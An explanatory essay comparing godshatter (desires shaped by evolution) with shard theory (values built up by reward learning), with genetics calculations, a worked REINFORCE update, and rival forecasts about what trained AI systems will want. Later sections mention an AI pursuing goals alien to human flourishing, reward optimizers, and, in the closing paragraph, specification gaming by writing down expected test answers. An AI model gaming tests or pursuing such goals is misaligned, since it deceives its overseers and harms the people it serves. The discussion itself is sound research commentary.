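# Godshatter and Shard Theory: Evolved Desires and Learned Desires

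## Two meanings of "shard"

Godshatter and shard theory are two accounts of where desires come from, and they give different but equally good explanations of why a child likes juice. The godshatter explanation is that sugar carries calories, which were often scarce, so ancestors who liked sugar left more descendants than those who were indifferent to it. Shard theory instead explains the desire by what the child has learned. When she drank some juice, the taste set off a reward in her brain, and the reward strengthened whatever she had been thinking and doing just before, so she now reaches for the pouch when she sees it.

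Both answers can be true. The first explains why nearly all humans find sweetness rewarding, and the second explains why this child wants this drink and knows how to get it. People can confuse the two because the product of either process can be called a "shard". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the word in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* for the desires that humans evolved through natural selection. In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), used it for something that reward builds up in a single brain or artificial network as it learns.

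### From genes to a taste for juice

Getting from the ancestors to the child takes three stages. They run on different timescales, and a different thing changes in each.

Selection among genes comes first, and it takes many generations. Individuals differ in their genes, some of the differences affect how much they reproduce, and the variants that help become more common. What counts is *inclusive genetic fitness*: how well an organism's genes spread, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives who share those genes. Yudkowsky gives the case of a sister, who has an even chance of sharing any variation in one's genome. A rare variant can therefore spread even if it costs its bearer a child, provided it brings her sister, say, three extra children. The lost child had one chance in two of carrying the variant. Each niece or nephew has one in four, and three quarters is more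 than a half. (Read the Sequences' *Glossary*, a community-made list of Yudkowsky's terms, credits inclusive fitness to genes and not to organisms. That is a difference in bookkeeping, and the argument about desires survives it.)

Genes then build brains. The second stage is the *reward circuitry*, the circuits in those brains that respond to particular events, such as a sweet taste, with a signal that changes the brain. This circuitry is useful because an animal cannot work out that sugary food in the fall becomes stored fat, that the fat will keep it alive through the winter, and that it can then mate in spring and have offspring in summer. A circuit that responds immediately to sweetness doesn't require that foresight. In Yudkowsky's account, the signal has a short-distance link to what the animal has just done and a long-distance link to reproduction, and the short-distance link makes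 it usable for learning.

The third stage is *within-lifetime learning*. A circuit that responds to sweetness doesn't encode where the local apple trees are or what a juice pouch looks like. The animal has to learn these things, and learning them changes the connections between its nerve cells. These changes exist only in that animal's brain and are lost when it dies. The child's own children will inherit the circuit that responds to sugar, but they will have to discover juice for themselves.

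### Reward, policy and credit

In this literature, *reward* is the signal that the reward circuitry supplies to learning. A reward in this sense is an event that changes the learner, whereas the everyday word suggests a prize that the learner is after. Whether the learner comes to want rewards for their own sake is a separate question, on which people disagree.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning from signals of this kind. The learner acts, a reward follows or doesn't, and actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. Engineers use the same method on artificial neural networks, which are large webs of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The engineers do the job that genes do for an animal by setting up a rule that awards a number for some outcome, such as each piece of trash a robot puts in the bin. A training procedure then uses those numbers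 to adjust the connections. The result is a *policy*, the learned mapping from an agent's situation to its actions. A child has a policy too, though nobody could write much of it down. For example, a thirsty child reaches for the pouch when it is in view and complains when it is empty.

A reward usually follows many events, only some of which helped bring it about. *Credit assignment* is the part of learning that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke, and extends them to similar situations. After enough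 such episodes, the person has a standing inclination toward friends that influences later decisions.

Credit can also be misassigned. If the person happened to be humming before the friend smiled, the humming may gain a little strength too. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) explains that this tends to correct itself over time, because a computation that really leads to reward will keep doing so and gain strength each time, while a coincidence is unlikely to keep recurring.

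### Evolved desires and learned shards

An *evolved desire*, the 2007 sense of "shard", is a taste or drive that exists because it once went with reproductive success. Yudkowsky's examples include the taste for sugar and fat, love for one's sons and daughters, the pursuit of status and of sex, singing and dancing, and learning for the love of it. These desires can persist after that link is gone, so chocolate and sex with birth control satisfy them whether or not they lead to more descendants. The essay's thesis is that fitness, the only criterion of natural selection, never became a human goal itself.

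A *learned shard*, the 2022 sense, is a set of computations that similar past rewards have strengthened and that are active in certain contexts. A circuit's *context* is the input it receives at a given moment, which can come from the eyes and ears or from other parts of the same brain. In Udell's example of a baby and a lollipop, a bright red disk in the middle of the baby's visual field comes to trigger reaching and eating, because these actions have led to a sweet taste in that situation before. The same computations stay inactive when no red disk is in view.

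Such computations can also link up. Suppose the baby cries for no particular reason, and the crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to see. The baby grabs it, the taste triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the crying along with the eating. The shard began as little more than a reflex, but now it can also help the baby get lollipops that are out of reach. According to the theory, the inclination toward friends in CHAI's example is the same sort of thing on a much larger scale, but the lollipop example alone does not show that reinforcement can turn a grabbing reflex into friendship.

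The two senses of "shard" are far apart. A child who grows up without ever encountering juice still has the evolved desire for sweetness, because the circuit that responds to it came with her genes, but she has no juice shard. A child who drinks juice every day has both. If that child never gets juice again, her juice shard may weaken, but the circuit will stay as it was. The human species would lose that circuit only if selection worked against it for many generations.

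The two senses of "shard" are easy to reconcile for the desire for sugar, because the tongue can detect sweetness. Yudkowsky's list also includes status and the love of learning, which no sense organ detects. It is unclear how much of the desire for status comes from selection and how much each person builds up from simpler rewards, so the two senses can become rival explanations of that desire.

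### How the word passed from one theory to the other

Yudkowsky took his title from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a 1992 science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge, in which superhuman intelligences called Powers live at the edge of the galaxy. As a Power called Old One dies, it forces vast amounts of information into the mind of a human, Pham Nuwen. According to SuperSummary's guide, *godshatter* is the novel's term for a dying Power loading its knowledge into a lesser being. In her Reactor review, Jo Walton describes Pham as a trader "with pieces of a god in his head".

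In the essay, natural selection plays the god, and human tastes are the pieces. Yudkowsky borrows the idea loosely, because selection has no purposes to pass on, while Old One acts on purpose and has a mission for Pham, who fears becoming less human and more of a tool as the godshatter takes hold. When the humans in Yudkowsky's essay finally learn about evolution, they ask what fun there would be in obsessing over fitness and go back to their music.

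Turner has explained in a comment how the word came to shard theory. He had concluded that human values are influences on decisions, each of which becomes active in certain contexts, and he needed a noun for one such influence. He suggested "shards of value" to Pope with Yudkowsky's "shard of desire" in mind. (He denies the joke that he chose it only because it sounds good.)

Turner also liked the image of a crystal. A crystal looks slightly different from each face, and a shard of value can have facets that show up in different situations. Crystals grow, and a shard gains influence each time reward strengthens it. A crystal's early lattice constrains its later shape, and Turner expected something similar of values. For example, a shard for bananas leads to more banana-eating, which brings more reward, which makes the shard larger and more sophisticated. Finally, the word "shard" suggests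 some rigidity and a piece of a whole. Turner guessed that a person's shards might eventually form such a whole by bargaining their way to a single consistent set of preferences.

Turner kept Yudkowsky's word "shard" but used it for a different mechanism. Yudkowsky's shards are the pieces left after a single goal splintered, while Turner's start as small habits that grow and may eventually form a whole. Someone who reads the two in order could easily mistake Turner's shards for a refinement of Yudkowsky's.

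### Two forecasts about AI

The difference matters because people have used each sense of "shard" to predict what trained AI systems will want. Developers train a network until it behaves well by some measure, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so they have to forecast what it will pursue in new circumstances.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason from evolved desires in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, using what Soares described on the podcast Clearer Thinking as an analogy to humans and human evolution. In SuperSummary's retelling of the book, the main example is again a taste for sweet things. Selection favored calorie-rich food and produced taste buds that favor sugar, fat and salt. Yet people often prefer ice cream to honeyed and salted bear fat, which has more calories, and some deliberately eat sucralose, a sweetener chosen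 for having almost none. The economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the general claim in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* as saying that you can predict little about what a mind will want outside the conditions that produced it just from knowing that selection or training produced it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that learned to win human approval might, once it had more power over its surroundings, pursue something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

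Pope and Turner reason from learned shards. The podcast AXRP, in a 2023 interview with Pope, introduced their theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. One essay in *Shard Theory*, a 2022 series by Pope, Turner and colleagues, is titled "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" (AGI is AI with abilities as general as a human's). On this view, a trained network is like the child in the kitchen, or the adult who has learned from her friends' smiles to seek their company. *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?*, a 2024 post, suggests that the theory might also apply to AI, since developers often train it with reinforcement learning too. Turner's forecast is much milder than Yudkowsky's. He thinks an AI could turn out acceptably without a perfect mixture of shards, because the stronger its shards for human welfare, the more that welfare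 will weigh in its decisions.

Both forecasts use humans as their evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on human evolution, so they compare an AI's training to natural selection, even though an AI has no evolutionary ancestors and cannot have evolved desires in the strict sense. Pope and Turner draw on how people learn within a lifetime and compare training to childhood. Either pair could predict that training will fill an AI with "shards of desire", but they would mean nearly opposite things by it.

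## Desires as fragments of evolution's goal

The idea behind godshatter predates Yudkowsky's essay and comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. It comes above all from two of the field's founders, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) disagreed with biologists who treated people as if they were striving to leave as many descendants as possible. Over many generations, selection retains whatever spreads genes, while some mechanisms inside an animal's head pursue goals. Tooby and Cosmides called it a "seductive error" to treat the two as one process and conclude that animals must want fitness because selection favors it.

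An animal has a set of *adaptations*, inherited mechanisms that became standard in its species because they once helped their bearers, or their bearers' relatives, to reproduce. These mechanisms respond to whatever the animal's surroundings supply. Tooby and Cosmides later described organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers, and Yudkowsky adopted the phrase. When an animal's behavior still serves reproduction, it does so because today's surroundings still resemble the ones in which the mechanism evolved.

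Their best example is a mechanism that prevented inbreeding among foragers. People who live closely together in the first years of life tend to feel no sexual interest in each other as adults, and among foragers such children were often siblings. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and they too showed no sexual interest in each other later, though they would have made suitable partners. A biologist who assumes that people maximize fitness has to look for a hidden reproductive benefit in avoiding these partners, and with enough ingenuity can always find one. The adaptation account doesn't need one, because the mechanism treats early closeness as a sign of kinship even when the children are unrelated.

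### A creature that wants only fitness

Tooby and Cosmides thought that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" was probably impossible to build into any computational system. Yudkowsky disagrees, and *Thou Art Godshatter* describes what a creature with that goal would be like. It would have sex only to reproduce, so it would see no point in sex with birth control. It would eat because it had worked out that reproduction requires food, and it would give up candy as soon as candy became harmful. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until they themselves became too sick to be a net help, and then kill themselves.

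The essay, as published on Read the Sequences, answers the objection that a creature without hunger would starve. If the creature values reproduction and knows that starving animals don't reproduce, it will eat for that reason. Likewise, if it knows that exploring with no particular purpose is often useful, it will explore without needing curiosity. On this view, a drive stands in for a piece of knowledge. Human curiosity responds to some features of a problem and ignores others, and this selectiveness is in effect a record of which kinds of inquiry left ancestors with more descendants. In principle, someone could translate every such drive into an explicit fact, leaving reproduction as the only desire.

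Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that in a world this big, someone almost certainly knows what inclusive genetic fitness is and wants to maximize their own. If so, a human brain can at least have that goal. Achieving it is much harder. Yudkowsky says that an agent would fail without detailed knowledge of the causes of reproductive success, such as the trading of favors between unrelated animals. Biologists worked out most of these causes only in the last century.

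The simplest reason our ancestors didn't want fitness is that none of them had the concept. That can't be the whole reason, though, because genes might have supplied the concept at birth, along with strategies for acting on it. The essay rejects this possibility because selection keeps small changes to brains that already function. Tooby and Cosmides compare a lineage to a ship that never goes into dry dock, so the crew has to repair it plank by plank while keeping it afloat.

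Animals had been learning from reward circuitry for millions of years before humanlike primates appeared. When brains evolved that could plan ahead across many kinds of problems, a fairly simple change was enough to direct that planning toward existing rewards, such as calories and sex. Replacing all those rewards with one abstract goal would have required many coordinated changes at once. Yudkowsky writes that a human engineer might make those changes in a redesign, but evolution doesn't work like an engineer, and he cites the backward retina as an example.

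An intelligent planner that serves the old rewards will sooner or later look for ways to get the reward without the reproduction. It invents condoms and cookies, which a pure fitness-seeker would have no reason to invent. Hence the line that gave both theories their word: "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." (A utility function is a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for whoever holds it.)

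Yudkowsky doesn't regret that evolution's single goal splintered into many human desires. Humans evolved tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge, so they would find a universe full of efficient replicators dreary. He knows that this judgment comes from evolved desires, but doesn't see that as a problem. He also allows that another billion years of selection might produce creatures that truly seek fitness, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, who stayed biological too long.

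According to Yudkowsky, desires are partly learned rather than installed in finished form by genes. Genes build a brain that generates a reward for eating fatty food, and after that "it's up to the organism to learn which prey animals are tastiest".

### Two speeds of learning

A companion essay by Yudkowsky explains this division of labor. Even a simple helpful mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread through a population, which is longer than a nut tree lives, so a squirrel has to find its nuts with a brain that learns by looking. Such a brain learns quickly, but only a narrow range of things. A squirrel can learn the way to a tree but will never learn how to build a glider, whereas selection slowly gave the ancestors of flying squirrels bodies that could glide.

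Selection can solve such a wide range of problems because nothing has to understand the solution. If a variant improves any step between a meal and the offspring born months later, animals that carry it leave more offspring and the variant spreads, even though no squirrel can foresee the result. Yudkowsky cites a 1970 experiment in which chimpanzees had to choose between two keys. One key opened the first of five transparent boxes. Each box held the key to the next, and the last held food. The other key started a series that led nowhere. The chimpanzees learned to choose correctly, which takes planning, but far more steps separate eating a nut from producing a litter.

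Reinforcement learning gets around the problem with a simple mechanism. It needs a sensor that detects calories or indigestion, a way of grouping similar tastes, and a process that strengthens the impulse to eat. If reproduction itself were the reward, an animal would stop liking candy when candy stopped leading to offspring. Yudkowsky uses the example of a bird learning to fly to explain why this would be impractical. The bird could in theory wait to see which wingbeats resulted in more eggs, but the eggs come far too late. (Credit assignment would also have to pick out one wingbeat from everything else the bird had done that season.) A lurch in the air comes at once, so the bird can learn from that.

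The drawback of this arrangement is that a brain can revise what it has learned after a few meals, while its reward circuitry changes only when the genes do. If food becomes plentiful, the animal keeps eating. Marketers can make this worse by studying the reward signals and designing products to trigger them. Yudkowsky admits that this picture is oversimplified, since evolution also gave learning many built-in hints. Learning is a large part of his account, so it is wrong to object that godshatter leaves it out, but he says little about the structure that learning builds in a brain.

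### How slow selection is

The gap between the two speeds is easy to calculate in the simplest case, where each organism carries one copy of each gene. Suppose a gene comes in two variants, and bearers of the better one leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the rest. Let *p* be the share of the population with the better variant and *q* the share without it. ICTS's *Selection Notes 2*, a handout for a population genetics course, shows that the ratio of the two shares grows by the factor 1 + *s* in every generation, so that after *t* generations

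*pₜ* / *qₜ* = (*p₀* / *q₀*) × (1 + *s*)*ᵗ*

Solving for *t* gives the formula in LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*:

*t* = ln[(*pₜ* × *q₀*) / (*qₜ* × *p₀*)] / ln(1 + *s*)

A variant with a 1% advantage leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that others leave. For it to go from 1% of the population to 99%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes about 920 generations (ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 9.19 / 0.00995). *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* puts the median generation time of great apes and humans at about 25 years, so the spread would take about 23,000 years. The variant would need half that time just to reach half the population, whereas a child can learn where the juice is in an afternoon.

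The calculation leaves out the early generations, when a new mutation spreads from a single copy. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses the formula 2 ln(*N*)/*s* for the number of generations a mutation takes to spread from one copy to a whole population of size *N*. With the same 1% advantage and a million people, that is 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years. A helpful new mutation has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading at all, so one with a 1% advantage has one chance in fifty, and otherwise disappears by bad luck.

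Adaptations with several interdependent parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also carry variant A. While only 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand. B usually can't spread until A is common, and a third part that depends on B usually can't spread until B is common, so a complex adaptation can take millions of years. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. This slowness is the basis for his claim that selection couldn't simply redesign human motivation when planning evolved.

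Selection can sometimes be faster. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy. A gene variant that preserves it is absent from Central European remains more than 5,000 years old, but LibreTexts gives its present frequency as upward of 70% in many European populations. By the simple formula above, going from 1% to 70% in 200 generations takes a very large advantage, nearly 3% per generation. In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides listed this trait among a few minor exceptions to the rule that human adaptations took their present form in the Pleistocene, before farming. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* suggests that such exceptions are less minor. It reports strong directional selection on many hundreds of gene variants within the last ten thousand years, based on DNA from 15,836 people.

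That corrects the idea that human nature stopped changing in the Stone Age, but it is a weaker objection to godshatter. When existing gene variants become more or less common, a population can become leaner or better at digesting milk, and perhaps feel some desires more or less strongly. Building a mind around an explicit concept of fitness would instead require many parts that depend on each other, and ten thousand years is only about 400 generations.

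### Why human values might not arise twice

Yudkowsky uses this history to argue for what he calls the fragility of value. Humans have many values, which came out of a long series of accidents, and he sees no reason to expect them in a mind with a different history. A mind that cared about everything humans care about, but never got bored, might find the single best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might love the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. He argues that one missing value can be enough to make the future worthless, although he grants that some could be missing without doing that much damage.

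Boredom evolved because it is useful, but Yudkowsky thinks a mind could succeed without it. Exploring is useful for as long as it is likely to turn up something better. A mind could calculate how long that is, then stay with the best option it had found forever. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake because that is how evolution happened to get them to explore.

In a discussion of the essay he put rough odds on other intelligent species having evolved the same things. He rated pleasure and pain as highly probable, because reinforcement learning is easy for selection to stumble on, boredom of the human kind as middling, and a sense of humor as improbable. (For an artificial mind that nobody had designed with care, he rated only pleasure and pain above "low".)

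Genetics partly supports Yudkowsky. If 49 out of 50 slightly helpful mutations are lost by chance, different ones would survive in a second run of human evolution. But mutations recur, and similar problems tend to produce similar solutions. Tooby and Cosmides cite an estimate that eyes have evolved independently more than 40 times, and different herding peoples came to digest milk as adults through different mutations. So another long-lived social species could plausibly love its young. Humor and music are better examples of traits that depended on chance, since it is hard to say what problem they solved. Yudkowsky's odds follow the same pattern, but they are guesses, and he gave hardly any argument for them.

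Calling human values "fragile" rather than just "contingent" is a judgment about what is worth having, and genetics can't settle it. One commenter called the tastes for salt and sugar accidents of history and said he would happily trade them for more interesting ones. Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values at all. Yudkowsky answered that the path that produced these values looks fortunate to humans because they judge it by the values it gave them.

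### Was there a single goal to break?

The writer Kaj Sotala objects that evolution never had one goal that could have splintered, because fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and isn't something that selection aims at.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, and 60% of the copies of a color gene are the pale variant. All 36 moths with two pale copies get to breed, along with three quarters of the 48 mixed ones and half of the 16 dark ones. In the next generation, the pale variant rises to 67.5% of the copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the pale variant has a fitness of 45 and the dark one 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and it would be odd to say she was selecting for fitness. The two fitness values only measure how much she favored one color. The equations would be the same if birds did the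 selecting instead.

In nature the favored trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better when soot blackened English cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks and shade out their neighbors, trees take over, and they all use energy to grow wood that could have gone into fruit.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that the breeder and the birds select moths differently. The breeder can pick a color on a whim, and her choice determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, a color becomes common because moths of that color survive and reproduce more often. Even when soot changes which color spreads, it spreads for this same reason. This seems right, and it is enough to support godshatter. Sotala's objection to the word "goal" is fair, since the word was only a metaphor for a process that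 has no desires. Yudkowsky's argument works without the word, because it requires only that variants always spread by leaving more copies and that human desires are mostly for other things.

Sotala also argues that condoms didn't suddenly separate human behavior from what selection had favored. Wanting sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a child needs years of care, and people limited their families long before modern birth control. He quotes anthropologists who report that the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. Foragers weighed children against other things they cared about, and so do people now. In a 2022 study, 78% of participants either had children or wanted them.

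Gao agreed that people still have their old desires, but said that the same mixture now results in fewer children. Sotala accepted this argument and objected only to a stronger version, in which modern humans do something completely at odds with what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky's condom example does suggest the stronger version, but his explanation of human desires requires only the weaker one. In Sotala's own account, selection gave humans many desires, from sex to children to making art, and each culture weighs them differently, which is close to a paraphrase of "a thousand shards".

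### The argument from human numbers

Jacob Cannell disagrees that evolution failed to align humans with its goal. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that humans are a great success by any reasonable measure of evolutionary success, with a score more than ten thousand times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence regularly led animals to give up reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of elephant cities, or traces of clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out. He adds that some people have pursued something very close to fitness, such as nobles preoccupied with bloodlines, and that if other desires ever failed to produce enough children, genes for consciously wanting descendants would spread.

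Critics in the discussion disputed the measure. One of them, TekhneMakre, imagined a gene variant that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, while every copy of it makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. That variant will take over even if the species dwindles to extinction. A variant with the opposite effects will disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous. Selection within a species therefore depends on a variant's share of the population, so a count of eight billion humans is the wrong measure. Cannell answered that selection also works between groups and between species, and can disfavor variants like the first one. TekhneMakre accepted that such selection exists but held that it accounts for very little of the total.

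Byrnes gives a better answer, because it doesn't depend on winning that dispute. He agrees with Cannell that humans have clearly not failed at fitness so far, but he distinguishes this from whether they want fitness. Most people have never heard of inclusive genetic fitness, and many who have don't donate sperm or eggs, even though they know it would greatly increase theirs. If men wanted fitness, he suggests, they might pay their life savings to become sperm donors.

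He also doubts that the past shows which goal humans are supposed to have met. The history of life so far is equally consistent with a process that favors copies of literal DNA and one that favors copies of the same information in any format that works like DNA. If people someday moved their minds into computers, they would fail completely by the first standard but might do very well by the second. Cannell objects that this hasn't happened and so can't count as evidence. The objection is fair, but it concerns how well the species has done, while *Thou Art Godshatter* is about what its members want.

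Cannell's suggestion that selection would repair any gap is sound in principle, and the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how long this would take. He notes that people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years, or about 200 generations. Suppose 1% of people then carried a variant that made them want descendants for their own sake and gave them a 1% advantage. About 7% of people would carry it today. With a 10% advantage, the variant would take about 2,400 years to go from 1% to 99%.

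## Desires as computations reinforced within a lifetime

*The shard theory of human values*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner posted to the AI Alignment Forum in September 2022, is about what learning builds inside a brain, a subject Yudkowsky wrote little about. Pope and Turner argue that genes supply some crude reward circuitry and a general way of learning, and that a person's values develop from these two things over her life, so genes don't have to specify each value separately.

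### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, starts out locally random. Genes may settle which regions connect to which, but the fine wiring inside a region begins more or less by chance, so a newborn has no circuit there that stands for juice or for friends. Inborn reflexes come from older parts of the brain. (Turner's claim of information inaccessibility, that genes cannot locate concepts a brain has yet to learn, builds on this assumption.)

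They also assume that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it is about to sense or think, comparing the prediction with what happens, and adjusting. Udell's example in *Shard Theory: An Overview* is guessing what lies at the edge of one's vision before looking straight at it. This builds a *world model*, the brain's knowledge of where things are and what leads to what. Udell thinks that highly intelligent learners need something like this predictive learning because rewards come too rarely to teach them enough.

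The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning, with inborn circuits supplying the reward. The inborn method of credit assignment may be very rough. Udell imagines one that strengthens whatever the brain computed in the last 30 seconds, except what it was already computing just before that.

CHAI describes prediction and reinforcement as the theory's starting points in neuroscience. The theory also assumes that the cortex starts out random, which is a stronger assumption. If babies are born with cortical circuits for particular social desires, those desires can exist without a history of reward, and much less is left for shard theory to explain.

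### From a reflex to a plan

The juice shard begins as a reflex, much like the reach for the lollipop. After a few rewarded grabs, a baby reaches for a pouch of apple juice whenever one is in the middle of her visual field. A pouch behind her has no effect on what she does, because nothing in her brain represents it yet.

Meanwhile, her world model improves until she can keep track of a pouch she isn't looking at. One day she knows there is juice behind her and turns around, perhaps by accident. The pouch is now in front of her, so the old reflex makes her grab it and drink. Drinking the juice reinforces the turn as well as the grab. Because the turn was reinforced in the context of knowing there was juice behind her, she is a little more likely to turn the next time she knows this.

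Pope and Turner think that a crude planner can also develop out of many reinforced computations. The baby has been predicting the results of her own movements, so she already knows, for example, that crawling around a chair shows her the other side. A computation that uses this knowledge to check whether a movement would bring juice into view, and makes the movement if so, will often lead to sugar and grow stronger.

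Together, these computations make up her juice shard. The grab and the turn are each a component of it, or a *subshard*. Pope and Turner present this history as speculation, and nobody has watched a juice shard form. The account is appealing because each step uses only what earlier steps have supplied, so the desire for juice never has to arrive fully formed from another source.

### Several shards, one plan

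A baby finds other things rewarding besides sugar, so other shards grow alongside the one for juice, perhaps for playing with toys or being near friendly adults. If each shard moved her muscles whenever it became active, she might turn to the juice, then to the adult, then back to the juice, and get neither. Dithering brings little reward, so learning tends to eliminate it. Her planner has to choose one course of action that takes several shards into account.

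Pope and Turner describe this with the metaphor of *bidding*. The juice shard "bids" for a plan when it affects the planner in ways that have led to juice before. If recalling the taste of juice has usually led to a trip to the kitchen, the juice shard will come to trigger that memory at useful moments. A tactic that has never worked will occur to the baby only by luck, because simple shards don't do any planning of their own.

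Biologists describe something similar in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Different regions of its outer brain each handle one behavior, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and each sends a signal whose strength depends on the situation. A deeper structure suppresses all the behaviors by default and releases the one with the strongest signal. This makes bidding biologically plausible, but it doesn't show that reward built the competing circuits, which is shard theory's distinctive claim.

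Bidding also helps explain some odd adult behavior. Pope said on AXRP that a person who assigned fixed values to Oreos and fitness would have no reason to hide the Oreos from herself. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an otherwise inactive shard. The shards active when she thinks about her health in the abstract can lead her to avoid seeing the Oreos. Udell similarly explains why so few people take heroin, even though people know how strongly it would activate their reward circuitry. They can foresee that taking it would form a new shard, at the expense of their present values.

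Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether shards that bargain well might end up acting like one consistent set of preferences. Pope used to think so, but he now thinks the bargaining would take far too much computation. Each shard matters only in certain contexts, so a person would have to predict all her future contexts to weight each shard properly.

### Why the shard aims at juice and not at reward

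Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), written under the name TurnTrout, that reward can build the juice shard without making the baby seek juice as a means to reward. His example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, she thinks about her friends, where the pizza shop is, and getting the slice to her mouth. The taste triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. It doesn't strengthen a thought about reward if she didn't have one.

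Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The person giving the reward need not value the rewarded act. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment* gives the example of training a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer gives the dog a treat when its front paws leave the ground for a moment. She has no interest in slightly raised paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand up.

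Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task and getting no reward. Such a person would rather get the reward of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. Turner accepts that such agents are possible. If someone thinks about how rewarding pizza will be while eating it, that thought will be strengthened, and the person may gradually become a reward optimizer.

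Most people don't want *wireheading*, which means stimulating one's reward circuits directly, for example with a wire in the brain. Turner attributes this to their shards, which steer them toward things in the world. Someone who likes juice and understands wireheading can foresee that she would drink less juice afterward, so her juice shard makes her less inclined to do it.

### One update worked through

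REINFORCE, one of the training methods Turner had in mind, is simple enough to work through by hand. It is a *policy gradient* method, meaning it directly adjusts the numbers inside a policy to make rewarded actions more likely.

Take an agent that can either grasp or not grasp. Its situation is a list of features, *x*, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Each feature has a weight, and the list of weights is *w*. The agent grasps with probability

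P(grasp) = σ(*w*·*x*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *w*·*x* is the sum of the weights of the features that are present, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. All the weights start at zero, so at first the agent grasps half the time in every situation.

Now put it in a kitchen with a pouch in view, so that two features are active. It happens to grasp, and it receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE changes the weight of each active feature by

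learning rate × reward × (1 − P(grasp)) = 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

A feature that is absent keeps its old weight. The agent's behavior after this one reward is as follows:

| Features present | Sum of weights | Chance of grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Pouch and kitchen | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Only one of them | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent is now more likely to grasp in situations like the one where it got the reward, and the closer the resemblance, the bigger the change. Shards are contextual in this sense. The kitchen has gained as much weight as the pouch, although it had nothing to do with the sugar. If the agent next grasps a pouch in the garden and gets another reward of 1, the pouch's weight rises by a further 0.38, to 0.88, while the kitchen's stays at 0.5. After enough episodes in different places, the pouch will matter far more than any room.

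The rule that changes the weights uses reward, but reward isn't one of the features, so the agent's decision whether to grasp depends only on the pouch and the kitchen. If the rewards stopped after the first grasp, this rule would leave the weights unchanged, and the agent would keep grasping with probability 0.73 in the same kitchen.

The agent in this toy example has no world model, can't plan, and uses features its designer chose. A richer learner might well represent reward, and the same arithmetic covers that case. If we add a third feature that is active when the agent expects a reward, and it is active during the first rewarded grasp, its weight will also rise by 0.5.

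### When the learner already knows about reward

Turner's original argument depended on the order in which an agent learns things. People care about their friends and interests long before they find out that brains have reward systems. By then, thoughts about friends have had years of reinforcement, while thoughts about reward have had hardly any.

He no longer applies this argument to language models, which first learn to predict text. In a later post, again as TurnTrout, he says these models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the training can reinforce computations involving that concept from the start. He considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

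Turner doesn't count cheating on a task as reward optimization, for example when a model writes down the answers a test expects instead of a program that computes them. He calls this *specification gaming*, because the model has found an unintended way to score well. It might have done so without caring about the reward signal. He admits the two are hard to tell apart, since different motives can produce the same behavior.

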